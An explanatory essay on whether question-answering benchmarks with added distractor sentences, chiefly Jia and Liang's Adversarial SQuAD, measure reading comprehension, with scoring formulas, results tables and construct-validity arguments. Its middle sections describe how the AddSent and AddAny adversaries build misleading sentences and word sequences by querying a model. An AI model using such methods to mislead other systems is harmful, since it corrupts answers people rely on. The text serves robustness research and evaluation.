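# Do question-answering benchmarks with added distractors measure reading comprehension?

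## Reading comprehension tests for machines and the dispute about distractors

In a reading comprehension test for machines, the system receives a passage and a question about it, and a scoring program compares its answer with answers that people gave. Some versions of these tests add a sentence to the passage to mislead the system without changing the correct answer. Scores often drop as a result, and researchers disagree about what the drop shows.

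Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, give an example that uses a passage about Peyton Manning, who at 39 was the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, the championship game of American football. According to the passage, the previous record belonged to John Elway, who was 38 when he won Super Bowl XXXIII with the Denver Broncos. The question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The system, an ensemble of BiDAF neural networks, correctly answered John Elway. When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

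The new sentence is irrelevant to the question. It gives a jersey number instead of an age, the number is wrong anyway, and the game is invented. But it resembles the question, and even contains the word "quarterback", which the sentence about Elway lacks. A program that only counted shared words would still have chosen Elway's sentence, which contains "38", "Super" and "XXXIII". So the mistake presumably came from looser matching, in which 37 is close enough to 38 and XXXIV to XXXIII.

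### The SQuAD format and its two scores

The passage and question come from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built from 536 Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into paragraphs and paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in it. To keep the questions from simply repeating the passage, they encouraged workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting on the web page. The resulting dataset has 107,785 questions.

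Every answer is a span, a stretch of consecutive words in the paragraph. Answering a question by copying a span from a given passage is called extractive question answering. The system gets no list of options, so any span is a candidate. The Elway passage, as Jia and Liang print it, has 66 words before the addition, so it has 66 × 67 / 2 = 2,211 possible spans. Far fewer are plausible answers. The original passage mentions only two people, Manning and Elway, and the added sentence introduces a third.

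Rajpurkar and colleagues concede that questions of this type are more constrained than the interpretative ones in advanced school examinations. But the constrained questions are easy to mark, because a program can compare two short strings of words. SQuAD does this in two ways.

Exact match gives one point if the system's answer is the same as a human answer and nothing otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that belong to the human answer, with recall, the share of the human answer's words that the system produced:

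F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Suppose the human answer is "John Elway" and a system answers "John Elway of Denver". Two of the four words in the system's answer are right, so precision is 2/4. It includes both words of the human answer, so recall is 2/2. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, and exact match is zero. The example is hypothetical, since an extractive system could not give a phrase that does not occur in the passage. Other answers to the same question would score as follows.

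| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Elway | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| John Elway of Denver | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Elway | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| John Elway, who led the Broncos | 2/5 | 2/2 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Jeff Dean | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0 | 0 |

Stanford University's course handout *CS 224N Default Final Project* (2021) scores the short answer "Einstein" against the correct answer "Albert Einstein" and also gets 66.67%. In the development and test portions of SQuAD, each question has at least three human answers. The scoring program takes the best match among them, then averages over all questions to produce the percentages that papers report.

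Partial credit matters because people disagree about where an answer begins and ends. To estimate human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer as the prediction and the other workers' answers as the truth. People reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set. Most mismatches were differences in where people marked the answer's boundaries, not misreadings. For example, one person marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", which gives an F1 of 0.67, as in the Elway example.

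The two scores can also rank the same readers differently. Stanford University's official leaderboard for version 1.1 of the dataset lists human performance at 82.3 exact match and 91.2 F1. In March 2018 an entry by Google Brain and Carnegie Mellon University had a higher exact match score than people, at 83.9, but a lower F1, at 89.7. By July 2021 the top system had passed people on both, with 90.6 exact match and 95.7 F1.

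An average F1 score also doesn't show what kind of error lowered it. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions perfectly, but its average F1 falls from 100 to 90 when someone adds a misleading sentence to each passage. The system may have switched to a wrong name on 100 questions, as with Jeff Dean. Or it may have kept the right name on every question but added two unnecessary words to 300 two-word answers, which lowers the F1 on each of those answers by a third. The added sentence supplied the answer only in the first case.

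### The test, the score and the ability

SQuAD is a test, 82.3 is a score on it, and reading comprehension is the construct, meaning the ability the test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs, which have to be inferred from scores, with a person's height, which can be measured directly with a tape measure.

People can easily treat a higher test score as proof of better reading. In January 2018 Alibaba's system reached an exact match score of 82.44, against 82.304 for people, a lead of about a seventh of a point on the stricter of two scores. Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension* quoted Luo Si, Alibaba's chief scientist for language processing, on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Bloomberg headlined its report *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than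 You Do* (2018).

Full Fact's fact-checkers rejected that statement in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018). One of SQuAD's creators had said that reading tests in elementary school are harder. The crowdworkers behind the human score were paid six cents an answer and worked at a recommended pace of about 24 seconds per question. Yoav Goldberg of Bar Ilan University pointed out that the dataset's makers wanted a benchmark for machine learning methods and had measured human performance to check the quality of the data. These objections don't change the score, since Alibaba's system did copy out the expected words slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

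Benchmark makers still often draw claims about an ability from scores without showing that the scores measure it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. For each one, they distinguished the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric and the claim drawn from the result. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the score measures the phenomenon.

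The worry about SQuAD is that a system can answer questions by using surface cues. These are features, such as shared words, position or answer type, that often point to the answer without the intended reading. If a question begins with "who" and the passage contains only one name, a system can answer correctly without understanding either. Jia and Liang argued that a system could do well on average this way if the cues worked on most items.

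Their remedy was to add a distractor, which is text that does not answer the question but may lead the system away from the correct answer. The Jeff Dean sentence is a competing distractor because it resembles the question and offers a wrong answer of the right type. A paragraph about rainfall would be irrelevant text. A system is robust to distractors when it gives the same correct answer with and without the added text. Its clean score is its score on the original items.

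### Three readings of a score

A score on distractor-added items could measure comprehension, only resistance to distractors, or an unknown mixture of the two.

Jia and Liang saw their test as a measure of comprehension and proposed it to reward systems with "real language understanding abilities". The reasoning is reasonable enough, since anyone who understands the question knows that a jersey number in another game cannot answer it. Later work also linked distractors to comprehension. In *QAInfomax*, Yeh and Chen (2019) begin by complaining that nobody knows how far reading systems truly understand language, and they cite the systems' trouble with distractor sentences. They then offer as progress a training method that raises scores on Jia and Liang's items.

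On the resistance view, the added sentence tests a narrower skill, which a system may lack only because its training never required it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, reprint the Jeff Dean item and ask what to conclude when a system fails such a test. The failure might expose something that this type of model cannot do, or it might equally expose a gap in the original training data that a few hundred examples could fill. Liu and colleagues note that both can be true at once. Some later results look like gap-filling. After training aimed at such items, a fairly small model in Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, scored 89.9 exact match with distractors and 90.7 without, but it would be odd to say that this training taught the model to read.

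These two views disagree most about the answer the system gave before anyone added a sentence. If the test measures comprehension, the switch to Jeff Dean is evidence that the system answered "John Elway" without understanding the passage, and that the clean score overstated its comprehension. But the system may have understood the original passage and failed only on the longer one, if the test measures just resistance to distractors. The switch alone does not show which view is right.

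On the mixture view, each side is partly right, but scores are hard to interpret. Suppose a system gets a distractor-added item right only when it both understands the passage and resists the distractor, and that the two are independent. The score is then the product of two rates. A system could score 60% by understanding 60% of the passages and resisting every distractor, by understanding 75% and resisting 80% of the time, or by understanding everything and resisting 60% of the time. Knowing the system's score on clean items only partly resolves this, because it can also get those items right by using surface cues.

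The question still arises with recent models. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The model scored 87.3 on the clean items, 85.0 with a random document added, and 37.4 with added text that a language model had written to resemble the question. The small drop with random documents suggests that extra text alone was not the main problem. The large drop is harder to interpret. The model could evidently answer most of these questions, so it seems too strong to conclude that it understood none of what it had read. But telling a relevant statement from a similar irrelevant one is also a good part of what people mean by understanding a text.

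Input length can also affect scores. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) examines long inputs in which a fair share of the passages are already misleading. Removing some of them raises scores, but almost all of the gain comes from the input getting shorter. Anyone who attributed that gain to having fewer distractors would mostly be measuring how well a model handles long texts.

Conclusions from low scores and from high scores therefore need separate arguments. Inferring a lack of understanding from a low score assumes that a system that understood the passage would have answered correctly. That assumption fails if something other than misunderstanding can cause the error, such as a longer input or a kind of sentence absent from training. For example, a hurried person can understand a paragraph well enough and still write down the wrong name.

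A high score shows understanding only if a system that did not understand would have failed, and nothing about the low-score case helps to establish that. A program that deletes the last sentence of every passage and then matches keywords would answer the Jeff Dean item correctly. Trained models can learn similar shortcuts. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that models trained with the distractor always at one end of the passage did well only on tests that placed it similarly. Jia and Liang had found the same thing when they retrained a BiDAF model on passages with added distractors. The retrained model did well on new items of the same kind, but it did almost as badly as the original when they moved the distractor to the front of the passage and changed the stock of false answers.

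## How Adversarial SQuAD was built and what it found

A program drafted the Jeff Dean sentence and crowdworkers edited it. Jia and Liang applied the same procedure to 1,000 SQuAD questions to create what is usually called Adversarial SQuAD. The sixteen published systems they tested on it lost, on average, more than half of their score.

### Adversarial accuracy

The ordinary score of a system f on a test set D is its average F1:

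Acc(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v((p, q, a), f)

Here p is the passage, q the question and a the correct answer. |D| is the number of items, and v is the F1 of the system's answer on one item. An adversary, A, is a procedure that takes an item, and sometimes the system as well, and returns an altered item (p′, q′, a′). Adversarial accuracy is the same average over the altered items:

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v(A(p, q, a, f), f)

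The question about the 38-year-old quarterback adds 1 to the first sum and 0 to the second. The f inside the brackets means that the adversary may consult the system being tested. When it does, each system gets its own version of the test, made up of the items on which that system scores worst.

Jia and Liang set two conditions on an adversary. A human must still judge a′ to be the correct answer to q′ given p′, since otherwise a system could lose points for being right. The altered item must also be "close" to the original. They don't define a measure of closeness, but without this condition an adversary could swap in a harder passage on another subject, and the new score would have little to do with the old one.

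Image recognition researchers can meet both conditions by adding noise too faint for people to see. Text has no obvious equivalent, because changing one word can change a sentence's meaning. Paraphrasing the passage would be the closest match, but in 2017 programs could not paraphrase reliably. So Jia and Liang left the original text alone and added to it. An added sentence meets the first condition if it does not contradict the correct answer, and they call such a sentence compatible with the item.

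They put the sentence at the end of the passage, a choice they admit was somewhat arbitrary. Readers expect a topic sentence at the beginning, and a sentence added in the middle might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, which could change the meaning of the original text.

### The four steps of AddSent

AddSent is the main adversary. Jia and Liang explain it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

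Step 1 alters the question. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" A statement that answers the new question should not answer the old one. If the program finds no word to change, it leaves the whole item unchanged.

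In step 2, the program picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, such as person or date, and chose one fake answer for each by hand. The fake answer for a person was Jeff Dean, which is why that name appears in a passage about American football. In the television example, the program identified the correct answer only as a proper noun, so it used the fake answer for that type, "Central Park".

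Step 3 uses about 50 handwritten grammar rules to turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. The result is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." The sentence is odd, but it keeps four of the six content words of the original question and puts a name where the answer should be.

In step 4, five crowdworkers each edit the raw sentence, and three others remove any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible with the correct answer. AddSent then tries every remaining sentence on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If none remain, the system gets the original item.

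The dataset card for Hugging Face's *Adversarial Examples for SQuAD* lists 3,560 rows for AddSent and 1,787 for a version with one added sentence per question. Both files mix original questions with altered copies. If each contains the 1,000 original questions, then about 787 questions received at least one added sentence and 213 received none. The 787 questions would have 2,560 altered versions, a little over three each. On that count, roughly a fifth of the questions behind every AddSent score are unaltered SQuAD questions, so the published drops understate the drop on the altered ones.

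### AddOneSent, AddAny and AddCommon

AddSent requires some access to the system being tested, because it depends on the system's answers to as many as five versions of an item. AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, so it requires no access and the test is the same for every system.

AddAny needs far more access to the system. It adds ten words, which need not be grammatical. The search starts with ten random words from a list of 1,000 common English ones and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, and keeps the one that lowers the system's performance most. It stops when the system's top answer has an F1 of zero. If three passes over the ten positions fail, the search adds four new random starting sequences and works on all five.

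AddAny needs the probability that the system gives to each possible answer so that it can pick the word that lowers the expected F1 most. Suppose a system gives the correct answer, "Prague", a probability of 0.9 and a wrong answer 0.1. If a new word changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the top answer stays the same, but the expected F1 drops from 0.9 to 0.6, which shows that the word has brought the system closer to a wrong answer. If AddAny used only the top answer, it could not measure this progress until the system switched answers.

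This takes about 5,400 queries for a single ten-word question. There are about 30 candidates for each of ten positions, so one pass through one sequence takes 300 queries. Three passes with one sequence take 900, and three more with five sequences take 4,500. Jia and Liang used a sample of 1,000 questions partly because of the number of queries.

*Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems* (Jia, 2020) gives an example of the search's output, using a shorter sequence of five words. The passage is about the inventor Nikola Tesla, and the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880. The adversary adds "tesla move move other george", and the system answers "george". AddAny could generate text that contradicts the correct answer, but Jia and Liang checked 100 of the items on which a system failed and found no such case.

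AddCommon works the same way but uses only the common words. Jia and Liang included it to find out whether they could distract a system without repeating the question's words.

### How far the scores fell

Jia and Liang developed the adversaries on two kinds of neural network, Match-LSTM and BiDAF. They used each as a single network and as an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks. The F1 scores are below.

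| System | Original items | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 7.6 | 38.9 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 29.4 | 41.8 | 11.7 | 51.0 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 4.8 | 41.7 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 | 2.7 | 52.6 |

Jia and Liang report that the average score fell from 75.7 to 31.3 under AddSent, 6.7 under AddAny and 46.1 under AddCommon. The average under AddOneSent, calculated from the scores in the table, was 43.4. With 1,000 items, each score has a sampling error of at most about three points either way, so chance cannot explain drops this large.

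They then ran AddSent on twelve more systems that they had not used while developing it. This was an important check because an adversary tuned on two designs might have found only the faults of those two. Across all sixteen systems, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Under AddOneSent the average was 46.6, so adding any approved sentence accounted for about three quarters of the fall, and choosing the most damaging sentence for each system accounted for the rest.

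The ranking of the systems also changed. The ReasoNet ensemble had the best clean score, 81.1, but scored 39.4 under AddSent. The single-model version of Mnemonic Reader had a clean score of 78.5 and the best AddSent score, 46.6. Jia and Liang suggest that one of its layers, which relates distant parts of the passage to each other, helped it gather all the evidence for the correct answer. They did not test this by removing the layer.

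The four procedures differ most in how well a sentence chosen to fool one system fools another. Under AddSent, the four main systems averaged 31.3 on sentences chosen against themselves and about 36 on sentences chosen against one of the others. They scored 43.4 on random sentences, so a sentence that fooled one system was more likely than a random one to fool another.

AddAny's word sequences mostly did not transfer between systems. On average, each of the four systems scored 6.7 on sequences built against it, but about 51 on sequences built against one of the others. For example, on the sequences built against the Match-LSTM single network, that network scored 7.6 and the BiDAF ensemble scored 60.9. The 6.7 average therefore mainly measures how far a long search can lower one particular network's score, not how a system would score on a passage that happens to contain nonsense.

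### Human readers and the worst of several versions

A drop in model scores would mean little if the added sentences also misled people, so Jia and Liang tested humans too. They showed each item to three crowdworkers, who copied their answers from the passage, and took the majority answer. If all three answers differed, Jia and Liang picked one at random. They left out AddAny because it requires thousands of queries per question, which is impractical with people.

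| | Human F1 | Average F1 of sixteen systems |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | 92.6 | 75.4 |
| AddSent | 79.5 | 36.4 |
| AddOneSent | 89.2 | 46.6 |

Human scores fell by 13.1 points under AddSent, even though other people had approved the added sentences as harmless. Most of the drop probably comes from AddSent's scoring, which counts only the worst answer among several versions of an item, so anyone who makes occasional mistakes will score badly.

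Suppose a reader has a 3% chance of a careless error on any version of a question, regardless of the added sentence. With five independent versions, the chance of getting all five right is 0.97⁵, or about 0.86. The reader therefore has a 14% chance of an error on the worst version, even though the distractors had no effect.

The same calculation with the real figures comes close to the human result. People scored 92.6 on the original questions. If that meant a 92.6% chance of being right, three separate groups answering the same unaltered question would all be right 0.926³ = 79.4% of the time. The actual human score on AddSent was 79.5. The match is partly luck, because a badly worded question would mislead all three groups, and about a fifth of the questions had no altered version. Even so, the scoring rule alone could account for most of the drop.

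AddOneSent avoids the problem because each question has only one version, which makes it the fairest comparison in the study. People lost 3.4 points on it, and the sixteen systems lost 28.8. If only about 787 of the 1,000 questions had an added sentence, the losses on those questions were roughly 4 points for people and 37 for the systems. The added sentences affected people, or at least crowdworkers, about an eighth as much as they affected the systems.

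Computer systems do not make careless mistakes in the human sense, and most give the same answer to the same input every time. For them, the worst-of-several rule selects the wording that works best against a particular network. This helps show how badly a system can fail, but it is less useful for comparing systems with people, or for comparing a question that has five altered versions with a question that has one.

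### Which answers the systems gave

Jia and Liang analyzed errors only on questions that a system had answered exactly right before a sentence was added. When a system then failed under AddSent, it took its answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The figure was only 27.3% for people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

Less precise answer boundaries accounted for far fewer of the failures. In 5.0% of its failures, the single BiDAF network chose a span of more than 29 words, which is longer than any correct answer in that part of SQuAD. BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer separately, so the added sentence could pull the predicted end towards it without moving the start.

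The added sentences were mostly sound. Jia and Liang read 100 that had led the BiDAF ensemble to a wrong answer and found only one that could count as an answer to the question. In that one, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which did not materially change the meaning. Seven others had small grammatical errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." Of the 100 sentences, 75 changed a name, 33 used an antonym, and 17 changed a number or date, with some counted more than once.

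A few of the added sentences were hardly misleading. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the adversary added "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the system answered "corruption". A reader who understood the question would not give that answer, even if the sentence were about Kenya.

The questions that systems still got right were shorter and shared more exact wording with the passage than the ones they got wrong. Four consecutive words of the question appeared in the passage for 41.5% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes and 21.0% of its failures. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the successes and 11.8% of the failures.

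Both patterns fit a system that compares the wording of the question with that of each sentence. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, so the added sentence remains a close match for a long question but may have almost nothing in common with a short one. When the passage repeats part of the question word for word, the original sentence can match better than the altered copy. The systems may well have got some of these items right by matching words too.

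In his dissertation, Jia traces part of the problem to SQuAD's guarantee that every question has an answer in the passage. A system therefore only has to find the span that seems most closely related to the question, without checking whether the sentence really answers it. AddSent adds a wrong span that also seems closely related.

### Overstability and oversensitivity

Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, because the systems they tested did not change their response when the meaning of a sentence changed. They distinguish it from oversensitivity, the better-known weakness in image recognition, where a classifier may label a photograph correctly and then change the label when someone adds noise that no person can see.

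Their example uses two sentences:

- Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880.
- Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881.

The question is again which city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the passage gives the correct answer, Prague. At the end of the passage, AddSent adds a sentence saying that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in a different year. That sentence is irrelevant to the question, but the system answers "Chicago", treating the added sentence as if it said that Tesla moved there in 1880.

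The terms can be confusing because the same mistake fits both, depending on which two texts one compares. If we compare the altered passage with the original, the system looks oversensitive, because it changed its answer from Prague to Chicago when the correct answer stayed the same. Jia and Liang instead compare the added sentence with one that really would have answered the question. The change from Tesla in 1880 to Tadakatsu in 1881 should have led the system to reject Chicago, but it didn't.

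Overstability describes AddSent errors well but the others less well. The distractor "Tesla move move other george" is not a slightly altered version of anything that answers the question. AddCommon fits even less well, because its search never draws on the question's words, yet it lowered average F1 by almost 30 points. When meaningless text changes a system's answer, it seems more natural to call the system oversensitive. A low score on adversarial items in general therefore doesn't show whether a system is overstable or oversensitive.

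Later work also found oversensitivity in reading systems. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) used naturally occurring changes to SQuAD passages instead of artificial ones. Scores fell for older language models, and newer large language models made some of the same errors. Training on altered examples reduced the drop in scores but did not eliminate it.

### Results since 2017

Jia later tested five systems newer than those in the original study. The best was an ensemble based on BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of ordinary text before it was trained on SQuAD. The ensemble scored 91.5 on the original items, about one point below people, but only 61.1 under AddSent and 70.7 under AddOneSent, both more than 18 points below people. The other four systems lost between 33 and 38 points under AddSent.

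More recent models of this type do better. In *Look Within or Look Beyond?* (2025), a RoBERTa-large model trained on SQuAD scored 92.4 on ordinary items, 77.7 on AddSent, and 90.7 on AddAny. The drop on AddAny is small, as one would expect if the word sequences came from searches against older networks, since such sequences never transferred well to other models.

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, trained 19 models of different sizes and designs. The best F1 was 84.1 on AddSent and 85.0 on AddOneSent, 9.7 and 8.8 points below the score on ordinary items. The gap was much smaller than in 2017 but had not closed.

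Some of the improvement may come from a change in scoring. Jia and Liang counted only the version of each question that the model did worst on, but the released file lists every version as a separate row, which makes it easy to average over all of them. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh seem to have done so, because one of their breakdowns of AddSent errors adds up to exactly 3,560 items, the number of rows in the file. Before any training on distractors, their larger model had an exact-match score of 85.5 on ordinary items and 68.9 on AddSent. If about 1,000 of the 3,560 rows are unaltered, about 28% of the AddSent items had no distractor.

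Gupta and colleagues may also have averaged. Their best AddSent and AddOneSent scores differ by only 0.9 points, whereas the BERT ensemble scored 9.6 points lower on the worst version than on a random one. Comparing AddSent scores across papers requires knowing which rule each paper used.

To test large language models, researchers now write new distractors more often than they reuse the sentences from 2017. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and added as many as four paragraphs that pointed to a plausible but wrong answer. GPT-4's F1 score fell by 14 points, even though it had helped write the benchmark.

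*MORABLES* (2025) asked models to pick the moral of a fable from a list, and altered the fables to make a wrong moral more tempting. Inserting a tautology lowered accuracy more than any other single change, especially at the end of the story, where AddSent also puts its sentence. The worst combination of changes lowered accuracy by up to 12.3% for GPT-4o, from 84.0%, and by up to 10.5% for Llama 3.3 70B.

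*Sieve and Sage* (2026) still found this problem in a language model that answers questions from retrieved documents. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the model's accuracy was 35.1% with useful documents, 24.6% with an adversarial passage among them and 22.8% with a conflicting one. The test with conflicting passages differs from AddSent because Jia and Liang's crowdworkers removed every sentence that contradicted the correct answer, so the systems they tested never had to choose between contradictory sources.

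## What reading comprehension is, and whether ignoring distractors belongs to it

The systems that Jia and Liang tested failed on passages that people could still read without much trouble. Whether that makes the systems poor readers depends on what reading comprehension is, which researchers have defined in several ways.

The simplest definition of reading comprehension is based only on answers. Christopher Burges of Microsoft Research proposed in 2013 that a machine comprehends a passage if, for any question about it that most native speakers can answer correctly, the machine can give an answer those speakers would accept. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) cites this as a general definition of the task.

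By this standard, a machine comprehends or fails to comprehend one passage at a time. The Elway passage with the Jeff Dean sentence is a different passage from the one without it. Most people can still answer the question about the longer passage, but the BiDAF ensemble answered it incorrectly, so it did not comprehend that passage. Its correct answer about John Elway doesn't show whether it comprehended the shorter one, because the definition covers every question that most native speakers could answer, and Jia and Liang's example has only one.

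### Definitions that look behind the answer

Sugawara and colleagues prefer to define comprehension by the mental representation of the text that the reader builds. They borrow from the psychologist Walter Kintsch, who distinguished three levels of representation. The surface structure is the words and grammar. The textbase is the set of statements in the text, with local links between them. The situation model is a coherent picture of the situation the text describes, and it draws on the reader's background knowledge and sometimes on images or sounds. On this account, comprehending a text means creating the situation model that best explains both the text and what the reader already knows.

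Their example is a story in which a princess climbs out of a tower window while her mother sleeps, and wanders into a forest. "Who climbed out of the castle?" needs only the surface structure. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" needs the textbase, because the reader must connect "she" with the princess and the climb with an escape. "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" needs a situation model. They concede that a reader might get the forest question right just by looking for a place name, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the reader worked at the level the question was aimed at.

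A reader with a situation model of the Elway passage would link a player, his age and a particular game. The Jeff Dean sentence would add another player in another game without changing Elway's age. But nobody can inspect a situation model directly, so a tester has to infer it from answers.

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that test makers should first write down what a reader should take from a text. For stories, they propose four kinds of questions: where things are, what happens in what order, how events cause other events, and why characters act as they do. In one of their examples, a dog called Rover runs out into the rain, barks when he feels it and runs straight back in. A reader should know that it is still raining at the end, and that Rover went back in because he would rather not get wet. People seldom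 write test questions about such things because the answers seem too obvious.

Dunietz et al. (2020) object to choosing a test's content by its difficulty, which they compare to training as a sprinter by picking whichever gym exercises look hard. The objection also applies to distractors. Adding a distractor to a SQuAD passage makes the question harder for a machine, but the question still asks for the same fact, so the test covers no more of the original passage than before.

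Dunietz and colleagues tried their approach on two stories, with 201 multiple-choice questions. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had scored 81.75% on the school-exam questions that came with stories of this kind. On the new questions it scored 37%, compared with 15% for guessing and an average of 96% for two people. When credit required correct answers to reworded versions of the same question, XLNet scored 20% and the people 93%. This is an old result from one model and two stories. Many of the wrong options also reused words from the story, so the test had distractors of its own. Even a multiple-choice test that starts from content needs wrong answers, and how tempting they are affects what it measures.

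Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) argue in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* that specifying the content is not enough, since a system could extract the right content by a bad method. Their example is the question of where the author of *Thoughts on Machiavelli* was born. The passage names Leo Strauss as the author and says "He was born in Germany". A person works out that "he" is Strauss and answers "Germany". A program could give the same answer by using the word "where" to restrict its search to places and then picking the place closest to the word "born".

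Their own criterion is for human-level competence at a task, and a system has to meet three conditions:

- It performs the task correctly.
- It relies mainly on information that a competent human speaker would also find relevant.
- It does so consistently when the material changes in ways that do not trouble competent human speakers.

The consistency condition is the most directly relevant to distractors. Jia and Liang's added sentences have little effect on people's answers, so a system that they often mislead does not meet the condition. But the condition only requires a system to be as robust as competent people, so failing on a distractor that also misleads them would not be evidence against the system. Ray Choudhury and colleagues also note that a consistent system can still make errors, since people make them too.

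The criterion is also relative to a task. A system could meet all three conditions for copying answers out of Wikipedia paragraphs and still be unable to infer why Rover ran inside. Ray Choudhury and colleagues think "reading comprehension" is arguably a misleading name for what such systems do, and would rather call it information retrieval.

A newer benchmark, *MRCEval* (2025), divides reading comprehension into understanding the facts in a text, applying outside knowledge to it, and reasoning. Understanding the facts includes keeping to the passage when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. This requires resisting a competing answer, though one that comes from the model's training rather than from the text.

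### Construct validity and its two threats

These definitions matter for a test's construct validity. The psychologist Samuel Messick described two general threats to it. In construct underrepresentation, a test leaves out part of the construct. For example, a history exam that asks only for dates leaves out most of what historians mean by understanding history. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when tiny print makes a history exam partly a test of eyesight.

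Whether comprehension includes ignoring distractors determines which threat to validity applies to a distractor-added test. Suppose system A understands 80% of passages and resists 60% of distractors, while system B understands 60% and resists 90%. Assume that neither uses surface cues and that understanding and resistance are independent. A leads by 80% to 60% on items without distractors, but B leads on items with them, scoring 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% to A's 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%.

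If ignoring distractors isn't part of comprehension, the clean test ranked the two systems correctly, and B's lead on the test with distractors is construct-irrelevant variance. If it is, the clean test failed to measure part of comprehension, and A's lead there was misleading. The scores are the same in either case, so further testing with these items wouldn't show which description is right.

Distractors produce construct-irrelevant variance when systems differ in how easily they are distracted, as they did in Jia and Liang's tests, where the ReasoNet ensemble lost its first place. A fall in scores is not enough to produce it. If A and B both resisted 75% of distractors, they would score 60% and 45%. Both scores would understate how much the systems understood, but A would still lead by the same ratio.

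Adding distractors to SQuAD does not make it test the parts of comprehension it already leaves out. Adversarial SQuAD keeps SQuAD's questions and their span answers. Dunietz and colleagues point out that this format excludes questions about events that the reader has to infer. Sugawara and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of SQuAD questions can be answered from a single sentence. A test made of such questions provides little evidence about situation models.

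Sugawara and colleagues also discuss the six aspects of construct validity that Messick listed, which include whether a test's content covers the construct and what consequences follow from using the test. They put robustness to adversarial attacks under consequences, along with social bias, because a system in practical use should not produce outrageous output when somebody tampers with its input. This makes robustness important for reasons other than comprehension. But they also cite Jia and Liang's results as a sign that crowdsourced questions cannot evaluate precise understanding. The two positions are compatible if poor comprehension can make a system easy to distract without robustness being part of comprehension.

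### Suppression in human readers

The argument for treating robustness as part of reading comprehension is that rejecting a competing distractor takes ordinary reading. If a passage says that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881, a reader asked where Tesla moved in 1880 has to keep track of who moved, where and when. Ordinary passages also contain competing distractors before anyone adds a sentence. The Elway passage mentions Peyton Manning, another quarterback who played in a different Super Bowl at a different age, and a reader has to reject him to answer correctly. If rejecting Manning is part of understanding the passage, it's hard to see why rejecting Dean, who appears in the added sentence, would be a different ability.

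However, a reader could sometimes reject Dean with less effort by noticing that "Champ Bowl XXXIV" and "Super Bowl XXXIII" are different strings. So the argument shows only that following the text is one way to resist a distractor, and probably the usual way for people.

*Language Comprehension as Structure Building* (Gernsbacher, 1991) describes human comprehension as building a mental structure out of incoming information, a process controlled by two mechanisms. Enhancement makes relevant material more active in the mind, and suppression makes irrelevant material less active.

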